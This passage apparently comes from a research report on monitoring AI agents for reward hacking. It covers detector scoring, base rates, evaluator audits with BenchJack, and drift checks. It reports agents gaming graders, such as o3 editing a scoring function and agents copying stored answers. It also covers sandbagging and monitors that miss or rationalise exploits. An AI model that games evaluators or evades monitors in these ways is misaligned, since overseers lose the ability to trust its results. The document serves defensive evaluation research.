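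Monitors that find very different shares of the exploits can have an F1 near 64.88. In at least half the logs, the exploit is a single command. On such a log, a monitor scores 100% if it returns only that command, 67% if it also returns one wrong command, and 0 if it misses the exploit. An average of about 65% could come from a monitor that finds every exploit but usually returns one wrong command too, or from one that pinpoints 65% of the exploits and misses the rest. A reviewer would much prefer the first monitor, but Opus 5 doesn't fit that description, because its recall shows that it misses many commands.

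Many tests require only a verdict on the whole log. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a model reads a transcript and estimates the probability that the user would want it flagged as a possible reward hack. Such a model can correctly flag a log because of a harmless command when the exploit is elsewhere. If the monitor must locate the exploit, pointing to the harmless command earns no credit. Locating the exploit also saves the reviewer time, because checking one command is much quicker than checking 264.

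HackBench can't measure how often a monitor would flag a clean log, because none of its 169 logs is clean. A monitor that flagged every log would be right each time.

### Whether inserted exploits predict natural ones

The overall scores combine natural and inserted exploits, and 76% of the logs have inserted ones. An overall F1 of 64.88 could come from about 75 on inserted exploits and 33 on natural ones, or from about 60 on inserted exploits and 80 on natural ones.

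Inserted exploits may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. An inserted exploit may stand out because a different model wrote it. A natural one may be easier to find if the agent states it in its chain of thought, or harder if it develops over a long series of reasonable-looking experiments. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an LLM judge with human review on programming problems in which agents could easily cheat. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, so natural exploits aren't always hard to spot. However, these problems are much shorter than HackBench's research tasks.

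A direct test would score each monitor separately on inserted and natural exploits, comparing exploits of the same type because the natural ones cover only a few types. The monitors' ranking matters more than their average score. If the best monitor on inserted exploits is also the best on natural ones, a team can use inserted exploits to choose a monitor, even if they are easier. But with only 41 natural logs, the comparison would be rough. If a monitor's F1 varies between logs with a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between its two averages has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, more than twice the gap between the third- and sixth-placed monitors' overall scores.

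### False alarms and base rates

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, did include clean logs. They repeated an earlier METR test, with some newer models, on agent logs that people had labelled for misbehaviour. In one log, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. Every model they tried identified this as reward hacking.

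At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean logs, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

OpenTools' article about the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% recall for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%. The counts were more likely estimated by projection than counted directly, since 3,000 false alarms at a rate of 5% would require 60,000 clean logs, far more than people are likely to have labelled.

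The ratio also isn't a fixed property of the models. If a share p of logs contain exploits, and the monitor has recall r and false-alarm rate f, its precision is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 logs contain exploits, and that the monitor catches 98% of them and flags 7.5% of the clean logs. Reviewers then receive 49 real cases and about 71 false ones. The same monitor does much better or worse when exploits are more or less common:

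| Logs with exploits, out of 1,000 | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 74 | 21% |
| 50 | 49 | 71 | 41% |
| 300 | 294 | 53 | 85% |

Rates of misconduct vary widely between settings. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of evading monitors in another 2% or so. Not all of this behaviour exploits an evaluator, but it suggests that serious misconduct is rare in everyday work. By contrast, METR found reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A detector's precision measured on a test collection full of cheating will therefore be far too optimistic for ordinary use.

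Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from its monitoring of coding agents. At that pace, the 120 flags in the example would take about a month to review. Raising the precision to 80% without losing any real cases would require a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to sort the real cases from the false ones. If a share q of all logs is flagged, then

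p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the example, q is 12%, which gives the correct answer of 5%. But the estimate depends on knowing f. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 7.5%, the same number of flags would imply that 6.5% of logs contained exploits. If it were 9%, they would imply 3.4%.

The monitors also have weaknesses that these rates don't capture. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse about 1,300 of their logs. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Opus 5, the best monitor on HackBench, but it refused to label the logs when given METR's original prompt.

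### Auditing the evaluator before the search

Log review finds an exploit only after an agent has used it. OpenAI's scans likewise found exposed chains of thought only after training. An audit looks for flaws in the evaluator before the search starts. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to run such audits.

The agent first maps how the evaluator works and where it handles anything a candidate could influence. It then looks for eight common kinds of flaw, such as reference answers within the candidate's reach, or an evaluator that accepts unverified results from the candidate's own environment. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the official evaluation, using only the information and actions available to a model taking the test. A high score without any attempt at the task proves the flaw is real,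 so assessing a successful exploit requires much less human judgement than assessing a flagged log.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues then had a second agent repair the evaluators. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it audited the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had design problems, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, that a patch couldn't fix.

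On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of auditing and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. On two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it reached zero, which means only that BenchJack could find no more exploits. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, in which the exploit scored 73% on OSWorld. A month later BenchJack exceeded 90% on it, so the earlier audit had evidently not found everything. A search also tries far more candidates than an audit, which makes it more likely to reach a rare flaw.

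The AI company Poolside used a coding benchmark whose test environments contained the reference solutions in old versions of the code. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how engineers removed the old versions, then reviewed a sample of runs and found several further layers of exploits. Patching the benchmark couldn't prevent the deepest of them. Agents could also search the web for solutions, according to the company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). For that report, Poolside used patched benchmarks, ran an LLM judge on every evaluation run and added manual review. It found no significant reward hacking.

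New flaws can also turn up during a search. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a trick that turned hard problems into trivial ones, and the automatic proof checker still accepted its proofs. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents could read and copy the trick. Some agents examined the suspicious proofs, warned the others and proposed fixes. An audit might have caught this flaw, because the checker relied partly on a list of forbidden words. If the audit had missed it, the logs and the agents' complaints would have been the only warning.

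### Checking a detector for drift

A detector's recall is an average over the exploits in its test set, so it applies only to a similar mix of exploits. If the detector's flags are only reported, the next batch of exploits will probably resemble the last, and the measured recall will still apply. Once a search discards flagged candidates, as Vesper does, the mix shifts towards exploits that the detector misses, and the measured recall no longer applies.

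The published accuracy figures don't cover this situation, because HackBench and Hall and Thompson both used stored logs, where the monitors' verdicts could not affect what the agents did. Recall can also change without any selection. Help Net Security notes that when developers switch to a new model, the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

One way to check for drift is to run a second detector and withhold its results from the search. Li and colleagues used a similar check in another experiment, where an agent wrote benchmarks meant to be hard for two Meta models. To see whether the agent was only exploiting those models' peculiarities, they also tested other models and never showed it the results. On one benchmark, written with detailed human guidance, the Meta models scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and an Nvidia model whose results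 were withheld scored 39.1. The benchmark was therefore hard for more than the two models it was written to challenge.

A withheld detector is less useful if it misses the same exploits as the one used in the search. As described earlier, training a model against one judge also made three withheld judges much less accurate. Where an exact check exists, it avoids this problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the evaluator used for the training reward checked only the last two digits. After training, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of the answers, while a full check found that 2.2% were correct.

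Teams can also plant known exploits among the logs and count how many the detector finds. With 100 planted cases, a detector with 98% recall misses two on average, and one whose recall has dropped to 90% misses ten. If the team investigates whenever there are six or more misses, it will notice such a drop 94% of the time, and it will investigate less than 2% of the time when recall is still 98%. The planted set needs new kinds of exploit as the search produces them, because a detector can keep catching the old kinds while missing the new ones.

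Planting an opportunity to cheat in the environment tests whether the agent will take it, rather than how well a detector works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes building these opportunities into tasks so that a program can record with certainty whether an agent took them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks by leaving material such as solutions or tests in a directory that the agent has no legitimate reason to open. Every recorded access is a real case of cheating, but other kinds of cheating go unrecorded, so the measured rate is a lower bound.

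Wahi discovered by accident that an impossible test can also expose cheating. Some agents had found stored results from earlier evaluations and were copying the expected answers. One test case contained a mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly, and the cheating agents passed it.

Planted cases can only test for exploits that someone has thought of. To find others, people have to examine a random sample of the logs that the detector did not flag. In the example with 1,000 logs, about 880 are unflagged and one of those contains an exploit, so a sample of 100 would probably turn up nothing. If recall had fallen to 50%, the roughly 900 unflagged logs would contain 25 exploits, and a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

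At 18 hours per log, nobody will read 100 of them in full. Reviewers can start with the submitted program and the commands that touched the evaluator, the test data or the results files. They should do this before reading the agent's own account, because Help Net Security reports that reviewers who see an agent's explanation tend to accept it.
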